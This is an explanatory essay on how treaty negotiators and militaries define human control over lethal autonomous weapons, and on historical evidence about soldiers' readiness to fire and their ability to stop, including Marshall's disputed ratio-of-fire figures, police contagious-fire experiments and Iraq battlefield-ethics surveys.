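# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and why militaries want personnel who can still refuse commands

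## Who decides to fire: commanders, operators and autonomous weapons

Armed forces demand both readiness to kill and responsiveness from anyone who carries a weapon for them. *Readiness to kill* is how likely a fighter is to use lethal force when the task calls for it. *Responsiveness* is the capacity to change course, whether by holding fire, breaking off or declining, when a commander calls a halt, the law forbids the shot, or new facts call for it, such as the target not being what the briefing described.

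An army needs soldiers who are ready to use force and responsive enough to stop. A soldier who will not shoot fails the mission, and one who cannot stop may kill prisoners or people who were never the enemy. One worry is that training or conviction can make soldiers so ready to fire that they are no longer responsive. A similar worry applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention in those steps. Because these weapons can fire without another human decision, the concern is whether anyone can stop them. For both soldiers and autonomous weapons, the question is therefore who can still change the course of an attack once it has been set in motion, and until when.

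States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The Turkish news channel Anews reported in November 2026 that they still disagreed about whether new rules should be legally binding. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of an attack a person must perform.

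### The steps of an attack

Suppose an artillery unit shells a parked truck. First, a drone crew, a forward observer or a radar operator notices an object. The crew and perhaps some intelligence analysts then work out whether it is an army truck full of ammunition or a farmer's truck. An officer with the authority to order a strike decides whether to attack, with what and when, often with a legal adviser available. A gun crew fires. Finally, an observer checks what the shells hit and reports it to the officer, who decides whether to fire again. A rifleman at a checkpoint may go through all five steps alone in a few seconds.

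Commanders and weapon operators belong to a *chain of command*, the line of authority that runs from the most senior commander down to the person at the weapon. Orders pass down the chain, and reports pass back up. Responsibility also follows the chain. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that militaries today generally hold commanders accountable for war crimes that their units commit.

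Commanders can set firing authority in advance, so they do not have to approve every shot. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, briefly describes how American forces do this. Under "weapons hold", troops may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A commander who declares weapons free has made a large part of the decision before any target appears. The soldier makes the rest of the decision when faced with a particular target, and can still choose not to fire.

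Software can take over some of these steps and leave others to people. The US Marine Corps has picked a robotic gun mount called Bullfrog for its mobile anti-drone vehicles. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, the machine detects, identifies and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator, who approves the shot. TechSpot objects that this reduces human oversight to one decision, which the operator may have to make under pressure and based largely on what the software displays. This objection is valid but incomplete, because the officer in the artillery example also depends on someone else's identification of the target. The officer, though, can ask the drone crew what they saw and how sure they are.

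The human decision can also come before the last moment. Horowitz describes the AMRAAM, a "fire and forget" air-to-air missile. The pilot usually launches it at an aircraft beyond visual range, using long-range radar data, and the missile then uses its own navigation and radar to find and destroy the aircraft. Few people call this an autonomous weapon, but the missile acts on its own after the pilot's decision, and any definition of autonomy has to distinguish those actions from choosing a target.

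### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs each attack whatever the technology. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The rule is hard to apply because a target's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, but a civilian bus becomes one only while an army uses it to carry troops. If the bus has gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon arrives, the attack hits a protected civilian object. Combatants also stop being lawful targets when they are surrendering or too badly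 wounded to fight.

*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. Destroying an ammunition truck may justify a risk to an empty warehouse but not to a full clinic, and the judgment can change as the clinic fills up or the truck drives off.

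*Precautions* are the steps that attackers must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians. These include verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing with civilians in mind, and giving warning where circumstances permit. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This legal duty to respond to new information continues after the decision to attack, for as long as somebody can still call off the strike.

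All three duties fall on people and states. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of CCW states, drafted elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they bear on the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon therefore still has the duty to tell a troop bus from a passenger bus, but must fulfil it beforehand, by anticipating what the weapon will encounter. The draft would prohibit any use of LAWS if the users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires.

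### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The December draft characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a single system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. "Engage" is the military word for attack. The three verbs cover the middle of the sequence above: identifying, part of deciding, and firing. A drone that only finds things or flies itself home does not fit this characterization.

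Two clarifications in the draft widen the definition. A system still meets it if a human operator has set the target's parameters, for instance by loading the radar signature the system should look for. A system also meets it if it is used only to injure people or destroy equipment, so a "lethal" system need not be used to kill.

The Group continued revising the text and agreed on a final version by consensus in September 2026. Just before the adoption, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how he understood the wording, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript of his remarks. The final text refers to what a system "is capable of", regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The Group had considered proposals to include those criteria but did not adopt them.

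The chair also drew a distinction that matters in practice, between attacks where the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying them out have themselves determined a specific group of targets and attacks where they set only a category. If a staff locates a column of tanks and sends a weapon against that column, the staff has chosen the targets. If it sends the weapon to destroy any tank in a valley, it has set only a category, and the system determines which tanks to attack. That second weapon still falls within the definition, even though the staff set the category.

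United States policy starts from nearly the same definition. Horowitz quotes the Department of Defense's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". The department defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the policy forbids neither kind and calls for both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

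The important difference is the word "intended". A weapon that could pick its own targets, but that its makers intend only for targets an operator has picked, fits the American description of semi-autonomous. On the chair's reading of the Geneva text, the capability alone brings the weapon under the definition. Transformer gives the example of the Bumblebee drone, used in the war in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can then complete the attack by itself, including the final strike. If that is all it can do, it falls outside both definitions. But Transformer adds that people stay involved in today's weapons often because of a hardware limitation and sometimes only because of a software choice. The chair's statement did not address whether a weapon lacks a capability that a software setting has switched off. The classification of weapons like Bullfrog, whose maker relies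 on software protections against fully autonomous fire, may depend on the answer.

The definitions also differ in smaller ways. Read literally, the December draft requires the system to identify targets as well as select and engage them, so it is slightly narrower on that point. Both definitions exclude specific groups of targets that people have chosen, but the American one that Horowitz quotes lacks the chair's explanation, and "specific target groups" could be read broadly enough to cover all the tanks in the valley.

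Neither definition fully settles what counts as selecting a target. Horowitz observes that if homing munitions select their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays an investigation by *The New York Times* into a more recent case, in which operators directed a Russian drone towards a Ukrainian gas station and its software reportedly picked out an object there, believed to be propane tanks. If the investigators are right, software chose the object the drone hit, which looks much more like selection than a missile closing on the aircraft a pilot fired it at.

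Campaigners prefer to define these weapons by what triggers the attack. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement by Human Rights Watch with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, defines them as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The ICRC's definition is similar. According to Outlook India's account of it, sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system attacks if the readings match a stored target profile. This is why, as Anews says, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

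### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy writers often describe the human role by its position relative to a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself unless the person watching it vetoes the attack. With people *out of the loop*, nobody has any role after activation. The American policy calls an on-the-loop system a human-supervised autonomous weapon and treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon, even though a person can override it.

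Outlook India warns that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the system's design, how a force deploys it and whether the operator can intervene in time. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack is on the loop only in name. The labels also give little indication of when the person acts. The pilot with the AMRAAM is in the loop at launch but may have no part in what follows.

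A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. It may sift drone video or intercepted signals, and it need not be attached to a weapon. It falls outside the Geneva definition because a person has to order the attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy considers that a serious gap. He calls the scope of the talks "very narrow", because armed forces are expanding their use of AI to generate targets (*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an Agence France-Presse report in Gulf News).

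### Five weapons on one scale

Weapons can be ranked by how close to the strike the last human decision normally falls, and by how much that decision settles.

The crew of a remotely piloted drone picks a target on a screen and releases the weapon, so the last decision comes shortly before impact and concerns one particular object. Software may help fly the aircraft or highlight shapes in the video without changing that.

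A program recommends a building or a vehicle as a target, and a person approves the strike. The person still decides on a single target, but much of the case for striking it comes from the program.

Close-in air-defence guns protect ships and bases from incoming missiles and aircraft. The operator normally chooses the targets, but when too many arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode in which the computer chooses targets and fires. Horowitz notes that an override switch keeps the operator on the loop. *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (E-International Relations, 2021) adds that such systems work within strict parameters that they cannot change.

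A loitering munition flies over an area searching for a target and then strikes it. Israel's Harpy targets a certain type of radar, and the last human decision is to launch it against radars of that type. Horowitz points out that the Harpy will destroy such a radar whether it is on a military base or on top of a school.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Gulf News, calls it autonomous in that sense, though it hardly identifies or selects anything. The December draft leaves room for excluding certain types of system.

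The ranking has little to do with how advanced the machinery is, since the mine comes last and needs no computer. Some governments have instead defined the term by sophistication. A 2020 Congressional Research Service brief, republished by Defense-Aerospace, lists the United Kingdom as a country that reserved the term for systems capable of human-level cognition. That definition would exclude both the Harpy and the mine, although no person chooses the particular target of either weapon.

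## How armies have measured and raised soldiers' readiness to kill

Unlike a mine, which explodes under anyone who steps on it, a soldier may fail to fire even at an enemy who is attacking him. Armies and historians have argued since the 1940s about how often this happens and whether training can change it. Much of the argument goes back to one American historian's estimates of how many riflemen fired in the Second World War.

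### Readiness and firing rates

Readiness to kill differs from courage, aggression, marksmanship and obedience, which armies also want. A stretcher-bearer who runs across open ground under fire is courageous but may have no intention of killing anyone. An aggressive soldier is inclined to attack whether or not the task calls for it. A good marksman may be unwilling to shoot a person. An obedient soldier fires when ordered to, but may or may not fire if an enemy appears and nobody gives an order.

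Nobody can observe readiness to kill directly, so researchers have mostly asked what share of the soldiers in an action fired their weapons. This firing rate can greatly understate readiness. Suppose 100 riflemen take part in an attack, only 30 of them ever have a target and permission to shoot, and 24 of those 30 fire. The firing rate is 24 percent, yet 80 percent of the men who had reason to shoot did so. The rate can also overstate readiness, because it includes men who shoot at noises in the dark or deliberately over the enemy's heads.

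### Marshall's 15 to 25 percent

S.L.A. Marshall, a newspaperman who became a US Army historian during the war, called the firing rate the "ratio of fire". Fredric Smoler quotes the main passages from Marshall's book *Men Against Fire* (1947) in American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*. Marshall wrote that, on average, no more than 15 percent of the men had fired at the enemy with any weapon during an entire engagement, and that only about one in four had done so even in the most spirited companies. He also wrote that three-quarters of well-trained, experienced troops "will not fire or will not persist in firing". The two measures differ because a man who fires twice and then stops counts as a firer only in the first. As exceptions, Marshall cited machine-gun crews, which he thought fired reliably, and one airborne battalion that reached 30 percent.

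Marshall did not think all the soldiers who failed to fire were cowards, because some of them faced the same danger as everyone else. One reason he gave was that a civilian upbringing instils a fear of aggression so deep that it unconsciously keeps a man from firing. He also blamed plain fear and a general tendency to let a few people do most of the work. History News Network quotes him as saying that fear of killing caused more failures in battle than fear of being killed.

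Marshall said his evidence came from group interviews. After a confused night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he assembled the survivors and questioned them together over four days until their accounts fit together. He then took the method to Europe and claimed in the book to have interviewed about 400 rifle companies.

Historians began to doubt Marshall's claim in the 1980s. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found that Marshall had implied he commanded infantry in combat, although his service file shows no such command. That is a reason to check his numbers, but it does not refute them. The problems with his interviews, which American Heritage describes, are more serious. Marshall's standard was to question a company for two to four days about one day of combat. Spiller calculated that, even on the most generous assumptions, interviewing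 400 companies would have taken him until October or November 1946. Marshall also changed the number of companies, giving 603 in lectures and "something over 500" by 1957. His assistant in Europe, John Westover, could not remember him ever asking who had fired, and the surviving notebooks contain no tallies. Harold Leinbaugh, a former rifle company commander who took Marshall's claim as an insult to his men, found one set of interview notes in a National Guard archive, in which soldiers repeatedly say that they fired.

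Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, concludes that Marshall's famous figure was probably a guess. Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea as a young lieutenant in 1953. On the two or three occasions Brennan described, Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two, asked what they had seen and done, and jotted a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought this was a very good way to reconstruct a fight, but he said Marshall asked about firing only sometimes, and didn't ask every man. Brennan was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier and had not seen Marshall at work in the Second World War, but his account fits Westover's well enough.

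Makin, the one battle that Marshall certainly studied in depth, suggests the opposite of his claim that most soldiers did not fire. The Army's history of the battle, which two colleagues edited and partly rewrote from Marshall's manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men. One morning an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Soldiers fired at bushes and kept firing after others shouted at them to stop.

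Even if Marshall's figures were accurate, they would not support his conclusion that most soldiers had a lasting inability to kill. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall rarely spent more than a few days with a company, so at best he learned who had fired in a single action. He could not know whether the same men held back every time. If the same fifth of a company fires in every action, the other four-fifths never fire, which would look like a lasting inability to kill. But if a random fifth fires each time, about 89 percent of the men will have fired at least once after ten actions.

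### Korea, Vietnam and the Canadian questionnaires

Marshall went to Korea in the winter of 1950–51 for the Army's Operations Research Office and reported that 55 percent of the infantry now fired. Accounts generally trace the usual figure for Vietnam, over 90 percent, to Marshall as well. Dave Grossman, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel and military psychologist, uses these figures in *On Killing* to argue that most people have an innate resistance to killing other people, so strong that many soldiers would sooner die than overcome it. He argues that armies learned to break down this resistance only after 1945, by conditioning their recruits, and his main evidence is the rise from 15 to 90 percent. In a later book he describes the increase between Normandy and the Falklands War of 1982 as a six-fold gain in combat effectiveness, which assumes that every extra man who fires is as useful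 as the first.

Grossman also cites the low killing rates of American Civil War regiments and FBI studies of police officers who did not fire. But a regiment can kill few people because its men aim badly or cannot see through the smoke, so a low killing rate is weak evidence of unwillingness to kill. He also argues that animals seldom fight their own species to the death, but chimpanzees, wolves and lions all kill their own kind.

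Russell Glenn's *Reading Athena's Dance Card* (2000) partly checks the Vietnam figure with a survey of American veterans of that war, most of whom said they had fired in combat. The survey is independent of Marshall's interviews, but it relies on old memories and on the veterans who chose to answer. There is also no matching survey from 1944 to compare it with. Glenn's results support the view that most American infantrymen in Vietnam fired, but they cannot show that training had raised the rate, or from what level.

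The best independent evidence from the Second World War comes from Canadian infantry officers, who filled in a long questionnaire about their battle experience after leaving the front line in Italy and northwest Europe in 1944 and 1945. The British army had designed the questionnaire. The answers then sat unanalysed in an Ottawa archive for decades, according to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*. Engen, who read more than 150 of the completed forms, says in his thesis, *Canadians Against Fire*, that they asked in detail about the use of weapons. When officers commented on the amount of rifle fire, they usually complained that their men fired too much, which wasted ammunition and gave away positions. A few mentioned men who took little part, mainly when writing about combat fatigue or inexperienced replacements.

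These are officers' impressions, and an officer taking cover could not see every man in his platoon. Some may also have preferred not to report that their men would not fight. But if three-quarters of the riflemen had not fired, it is hard to believe that so many officers would have missed it and complained of the opposite. British and Canadian weapons specialists had an even better chance to notice. As Engen recounts, they studied more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers, and do not appear to have found widespread non-firing either.

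Grossman has suggested that the Canadians fired more because their marksmanship training was already realistic. That could be true, and it would reconcile his theory with the Canadian evidence, but only if he gave up Marshall's claim that most soldiers everywhere hold back from firing. His explanation also fits poorly with the repeated instructions in Canadian training literature that riflemen should wait before firing.

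### Training soldiers to fire

The training that Grossman describes borrows from behavioural psychology. He reasons that people under stress do what they have practised and been rewarded for.

American recruits had typically practised by firing slowly at bull's-eyes 300 yards away. The Army's first change was to have them shoot quickly at man-shaped silhouettes 20 to 300 yards away. A silhouette pops up, the recruit has a few seconds to spot it, aim and fire, and a hit knocks it down. This probably helps soldiers notice a real enemy and shoot in time. A better score on the range is evidence that a soldier spots and hits targets better, but it does not show that someone who would have balked at shooting a person will now do it.

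The recruit then repeats the exercise until he fires at the shape with hardly any thought. *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) accepts that training can make killing reflexive and considers such training morally permissible, but argues that soldiers who later reflect on what they did and cannot justify it to themselves are likely to suffer enormous guilt. If this is right, drill can change how soldiers act without changing what they believe about killing, so a high firing rate does not mean that they accept it.

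Rewards reinforce the habit, first the sight of the silhouette falling and later badges and praise. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that rewards strengthen practised behaviour in general, but Grossman relies on the same disputed percentages as evidence that rewards increase firing in combat.

There is somewhat more evidence that group pressure makes soldiers more willing to fire. Marshall reported that men fired more when a leader close by demanded it, and he thought machine-gun crews were reliable partly because they worked as a team. Grossman adds that a group spreads responsibility for a death among its members, while an order shifts part of it to the commander. The British historian Richard Holmes noted that British professionals in the Falklands all fired, unlike many of the Argentine conscripts. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the group. The two armies differed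 in experience and leadership as well as in training, and a machine gun is better than a rifle for firing at an enemy nobody can see clearly.

A soldier's distance from the victim depends more on his weapon than on drill. Grossman argues that a gunner who never sees the people his shells hit has to overcome much less reluctance to kill than a man with a bayonet. This is plausible, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments somewhat support it, since fewer volunteers went on giving electric shocks when they had to hold the victim down themselves.

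Even if all five methods work, their combined effect is unknown. The evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the "before" figure is probably a guess. Between 1945 and Vietnam, the US Army also changed its weapons and how it organized its infantry, and it fought different enemies on different terrain.

### Other reasons for not firing

A soldier may hold his fire for reasons other than reluctance to kill. Canadian instructors taught fire discipline, which means holding fire until it will do the most damage. In a March 1943 training letter, General Crerar, then commanding a Canadian corps, passed on a complaint from officers back from North Africa that troops always opened fire too soon, which only revealed their positions. A company with good fire discipline would have a low firing rate for much of a battle.

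Soldiers often had nothing to shoot at. The weapons specialists reported in May 1945 that hedges, woods and well-hidden positions had limited visibility all the way from Normandy into Germany. A rifleman who had served under General Patton wrote to American Heritage that everyone he knew was eager to get an enemy soldier in his sights, but the enemy did not show himself. He added that a man hesitates to fire a rifle he will then have to clean.

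Fear is harder to assess because it can leave a man unable to move, as Marshall said, or make him shoot at nothing. In Samuel Stouffer's wartime surveys, American soldiers described the mistakes inexperienced replacements made. As Engen reports, they named shooting before seeing a target far more often than freezing or lack of aggression, and they thought seasoned men made all these mistakes much less often. A unit's firing rate may therefore fall as the unit gets better at fighting.

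A soldier's weapon also affects whether he fires. Brennan's carbine jammed the first time he tried to fire it in Korea, and Canadian troops found the Sten submachine gun unreliable. The mix of weapons in a unit matters more. Chambers cites work by Kelly Jordan, who accepts Marshall's figure for Korea but attributes the increase to smaller squads with more automatic weapons. Such a change could raise the share of men who fire even if riflemen stayed just as reluctant. In a hypothetical squad of ten, two men have automatic weapons and always fire, and a quarter of the eight riflemen fire, so four men in ten fire. If the squad is cut to eight and four of them have automatic weapons, those four fire and so does one of the four riflemen, making five in eight, or more than 60 percent.

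### Without the percentages

Some infantrymen in the Second World War failed to fire when they should have. Engen finds limited evidence of this from sources other than Marshall. Almost all of it is in American reports, though some of those reports also contain complaints of too much shooting. Nobody recorded how common the failure to fire was or whether the same men held back each time. An inborn resistance to killing may explain part of it, but the documents contain much stronger evidence for other causes, namely fear, exhaustion, hidden enemies and orders to wait.

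Training can very probably make soldiers shoot faster and with less thought. To find out whether it also makes them readier to kill, an army would have to follow the same soldiers through several fights and record who had a target, who had orders to hold fire, who fired, and how many shots nobody should have taken. American Heritage retells Spiller's story of a South Vietnamese patrol that walked into an ambush in 1971. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to work out where the enemy was, while a newly arrived American lieutenant jumped up and began emptying his magazine. An American captain tackled him and asked what he was doing. The lieutenant explained that he had been trained to believe only a quarter of troops fire in combat, so it was critical to set an example by shooting back at once.

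## Whether extreme readiness to kill makes soldiers unresponsive

The lieutenant in the 1971 ambush was ready to fire, but after the captain tackled him, he could still explain what he had been doing. A soldier who had stopped responding to other people would be much more dangerous, whether training or combat had made him that way.

### Three kinds of unresponsive soldier

To stop firing in time, a soldier has to notice a stop order, raised hands or a red cross on a roof, treat it as a reason to stop, and manage to stop before he fires again. He can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look quite different to an observer.

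*Unordered fire* is when a soldier shoots without an order and nothing in the situation justifies it, perhaps because a door slammed. It doesn't include shooting back at a real attacker without an order, because then the soldier is responding to the facts.

In a *failure to stop*, the soldier may have had good reason to start shooting. For example, his platoon attacks a trench, the men in it surrender, and the sergeant shouts to cease fire, but the soldier keeps shooting.

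*Blind obedience* is harder to spot, because a soldier who carries out any order also stops firing as soon as he is told to. His commander may think him the most controllable man in the platoon, and he would pass a test that only checked whether soldiers cease fire on command. But he doesn't respond to the law or the facts. If his commander tells him to shoot unarmed villagers, he shoots them, as some American soldiers did at My Lai in 1968. If he is ordered to clear a house full of enemy fighters and instead finds a family eating dinner, he attacks the family unless somebody changes the order.

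### The argument in five premises

The argument that extreme readiness destroys responsiveness goes like this:

1. Training can lower a soldier's reluctance to kill.
2. Stopping, sparing people and refusing orders depend partly on the same capacities as that reluctance, such as doubt, fear and attention to who is in front of the weapon.
3. Beyond some point, training that lowers the reluctance also weakens those capacities.
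4. Nobody can reliably halt or correct a fighter who has lost them.
5. An armed force cannot safely use a fighter whom nobody can halt or correct.

If all five are true, an army should not push its soldiers' readiness to kill past a certain level, even if it cares only about winning.

Nobody appears to have stated the whole argument, but several people hold parts of it. Grossman argues that training lowers reluctance to kill, though his evidence is weaker than he supposes. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay thinks that restraint depends on attention and that some soldiers lose it completely. The sociologist Randall Collins describes groups of attackers whose emotion keeps them attacking past the point where they would normally stop. The claim that an army cannot use such people is close to common sense among officers. The argument also needs the claim that *training* weakens restraint, which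 has the fewest defenders; Shay and Collins both attribute the loss of restraint to other causes.

If reluctance to kill and restraint have only a little in common, an army could remove nearly all of the reluctance before it began to weaken restraint.

### Shay and the berserk state

Shay treated Vietnam veterans with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *Achilles in Vietnam*, he compared their stories with Homer's *Iliad* and found in both a condition he calls the berserk state. In a description quoted in Deliberately Considered's *Berserk* (2012), he writes that restraint always consists partly of "cognitive attention to multiple possibilities in a situation". A berserk soldier attends only to destroying things, and cannot tell a civilian from a combatant or even a comrade from an enemy. One of Shay's patients went berserk, and his own men tied him up and took him to the rear.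 The patient has no clear memory of it but suspects he had become a serious threat to them.

Restraint and reluctance to kill could both depend on the ability to consider more than one explanation for what someone is doing. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from something behind him. A soldier who keeps both possibilities in mind has a reason to wait another second. If he sees only an attacker, he has nothing to weigh up and could shoot without being cruel.

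Shay does not think rifle drill causes the berserk state, however. According to NYU's summary of his book, he traces his patients' illness to senior officers' betrayal of "what's right" and to the repression of grief. He comes closest to blaming deliberate preparation for killing when he observes that superiors urged grieving soldiers to get even instead of being sad. That is a very specific way of making men readier to kill, and it worked on men who had just lost a friend.

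Shay also thinks combat can strengthen restraint. He lists control of fear and control of violent members of their own group among the capacities soldiers acquire in prolonged ground fighting (Shay, 2022). The berserk soldier in his book has no fear to control. Long experience of killing may therefore teach some soldiers to restrain their comrades, while leaving others in need of restraint.

Shay's evidence comes from what patients told him years after the events, and at least one could hardly remember what he had done. Shay had no comparison group of soldiers who were equally ready to kill but never went berserk. The patients' stories are good evidence that the berserk state exists and that a soldier in it may not respond to orders, but we can't tell from them how common the state is or whether training makes it more likely.

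An army might also fail to recognise the problem. According to Bookforum's *Hard Corps*, Shay believes a soldier who routs the enemy single-handed is probably on the "ambiguous borderline between heroism and a blood-crazed, berserk state". His superiors may give him a medal for it, but Shay reports that such a soldier is usually killed or maimed.

### Collins and forward panic

*Micro and Macro Causes of Violence* (Collins, 2009) starts from the opposite emotion, arguing that a mixture of tension and fear dominates situations that threaten violence. People in this state are mostly bad at violence. But if one side suddenly shows weakness, the tension can drive the other into what Collins calls a *forward panic*, in which the attackers do far more than they need to win. He told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that he chose "panic" because it implies "a strong emotional compulsion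 that overwhelms your higher brain function", and that the result is usually an atrocity.

The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Violence*, which draws lessons from Collins for military leaders, identifies the moment when one side turns away as the most dangerous. Suppose a platoon has been pinned down for three hours by fire from a farmhouse, and then the men inside throw down their rifles and come out. The law of war protects them once they surrender, but on Collins's account that is when the platoon is hardest to hold back.

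If Collins is right, a group can become impossible to correct for some minutes, which supports the fourth premise. But his theory counts against the third. Forward panic comes from built-up fear and tension, and a soldier who finds fighting routine has less of both, so training that makes soldiers calmer about killing might make this kind of massacre rarer. Collins describes a fighter with too much fear and Shay describes one with none, and neither fighter became unresponsive because of training on silhouette targets.

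A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Shedding light on the dark zone* doubts that observation and visual evidence can reveal what happens to people in the middle of violence. The doubt is fair when it concerns emotions, because a photograph of five men kicking a sixth cannot prove that they were unable to stop. It applies less to the order of events, since a camera can record that the beating began after the victim fell.

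### Police officers who fire because others fire

The best experiment on unordered fire used police officers. DeCarlo, Dlugolenski and Myers (2024), in *An experimental test of the contagious fire thesis in policing*, randomly assigned 169 officers from four American states to face a suspect either with or without gunfire from colleagues beside them. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Courageous Leadership*, the idea came from the police chief of Farmington, New Mexico. Five of his officers had fired about 46 rounds in one incident, and he wondered whether the number of officers had played a role. The researchers did not tell participants what the experiment was testing, in case knowing changed their behavior.

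In the experiment, as Police1 describes it, each officer stood between two others who were secretly following the experimenters' instructions. The officer heard that the suspect had threatened to kill himself, and to shoot it out with the police if they came. In a life-sized video lasting 11 seconds, the man walked away, turned quickly, reached towards his waist with both hands and pulled out a mobile phone. When the two colleagues held their fire, 49 percent of the participants shot at the man, compared with 92 percent when the colleagues each fired three blanks as soon as the phone appeared.

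DeCarlo and colleagues report that peer gunfire made officers over 11 times more likely to shoot, but this figure compares odds. The odds of shooting rose from about 1:1 to between 11:1 and 12:1, while the probability almost doubled. The researchers also estimate, using a statistical model, that officers fired about 72 percent more rounds. The simple averages in Police1, 1.13 and 3.21 rounds, are much further apart.

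The effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. A shot from the officer next to you is information, because she may have seen a gun that you missed. Some participants may have drawn that conclusion in a fraction of a second, which would be a mistake about the facts rather than a loss of control. Separating the two would require another version of the experiment, for instance one in which the participant can see that the colleague's view is worse than his own. The trial also did not test whether the officers would have stopped if someone had shouted "cease fire".

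The experimenters also did not vary how the officers had trained, but the commentary in Police1 suggests a link. On most firing ranges all the trainees shoot at the same time, so they may learn to treat other people's shots as a signal to fire. If so, such training would raise readiness and damage responsiveness. The writer offers this as a guess, and adds that trainers could undo the habit by including someone in the exercise who shoots when he shouldn't.

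### What American troops in Iraq admitted to

The US Army's mental health teams surveyed troops in Iraq almost every year, and in 2006 they asked about conduct towards civilians for the first time. They surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Army press release *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). About 10 percent reported that they had damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels.

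The troops' attitudes were harsher than their reported conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, fewer than half of the troops agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Only 44 percent of the soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The Sun Journal reported that the survey team had chosen units with a lot of combat exposure, so these figures probably overstate the problem in the force as a whole. But some soldiers will have kept quiet about what they did, even on an anonymous form.

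A second survey, of 2,195 soldiers in 2007, produced almost the same results. The general commanding one American division in Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, assessed the training in one brigade of about 3,500 people.

The training took 60 to 90 minutes, seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, and so on down, until each small group had discussed the subject with the person who led it in combat. They used clips from popular films, including one from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers in a rage and one from *Black Hawk Down* in which a soldier tries to work out whether a child is a combatant. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the 2007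 survey with 421 they surveyed about three months after the training.

| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

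The fall in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, could be due to chance, but the other changes in the table are too large for that. The soldiers may well have also become more likely to step in when they saw mistreatment. The number who said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone fell from 20 to 12, but the number who had seen any mistreatment fell more sharply, from 34 to 12.

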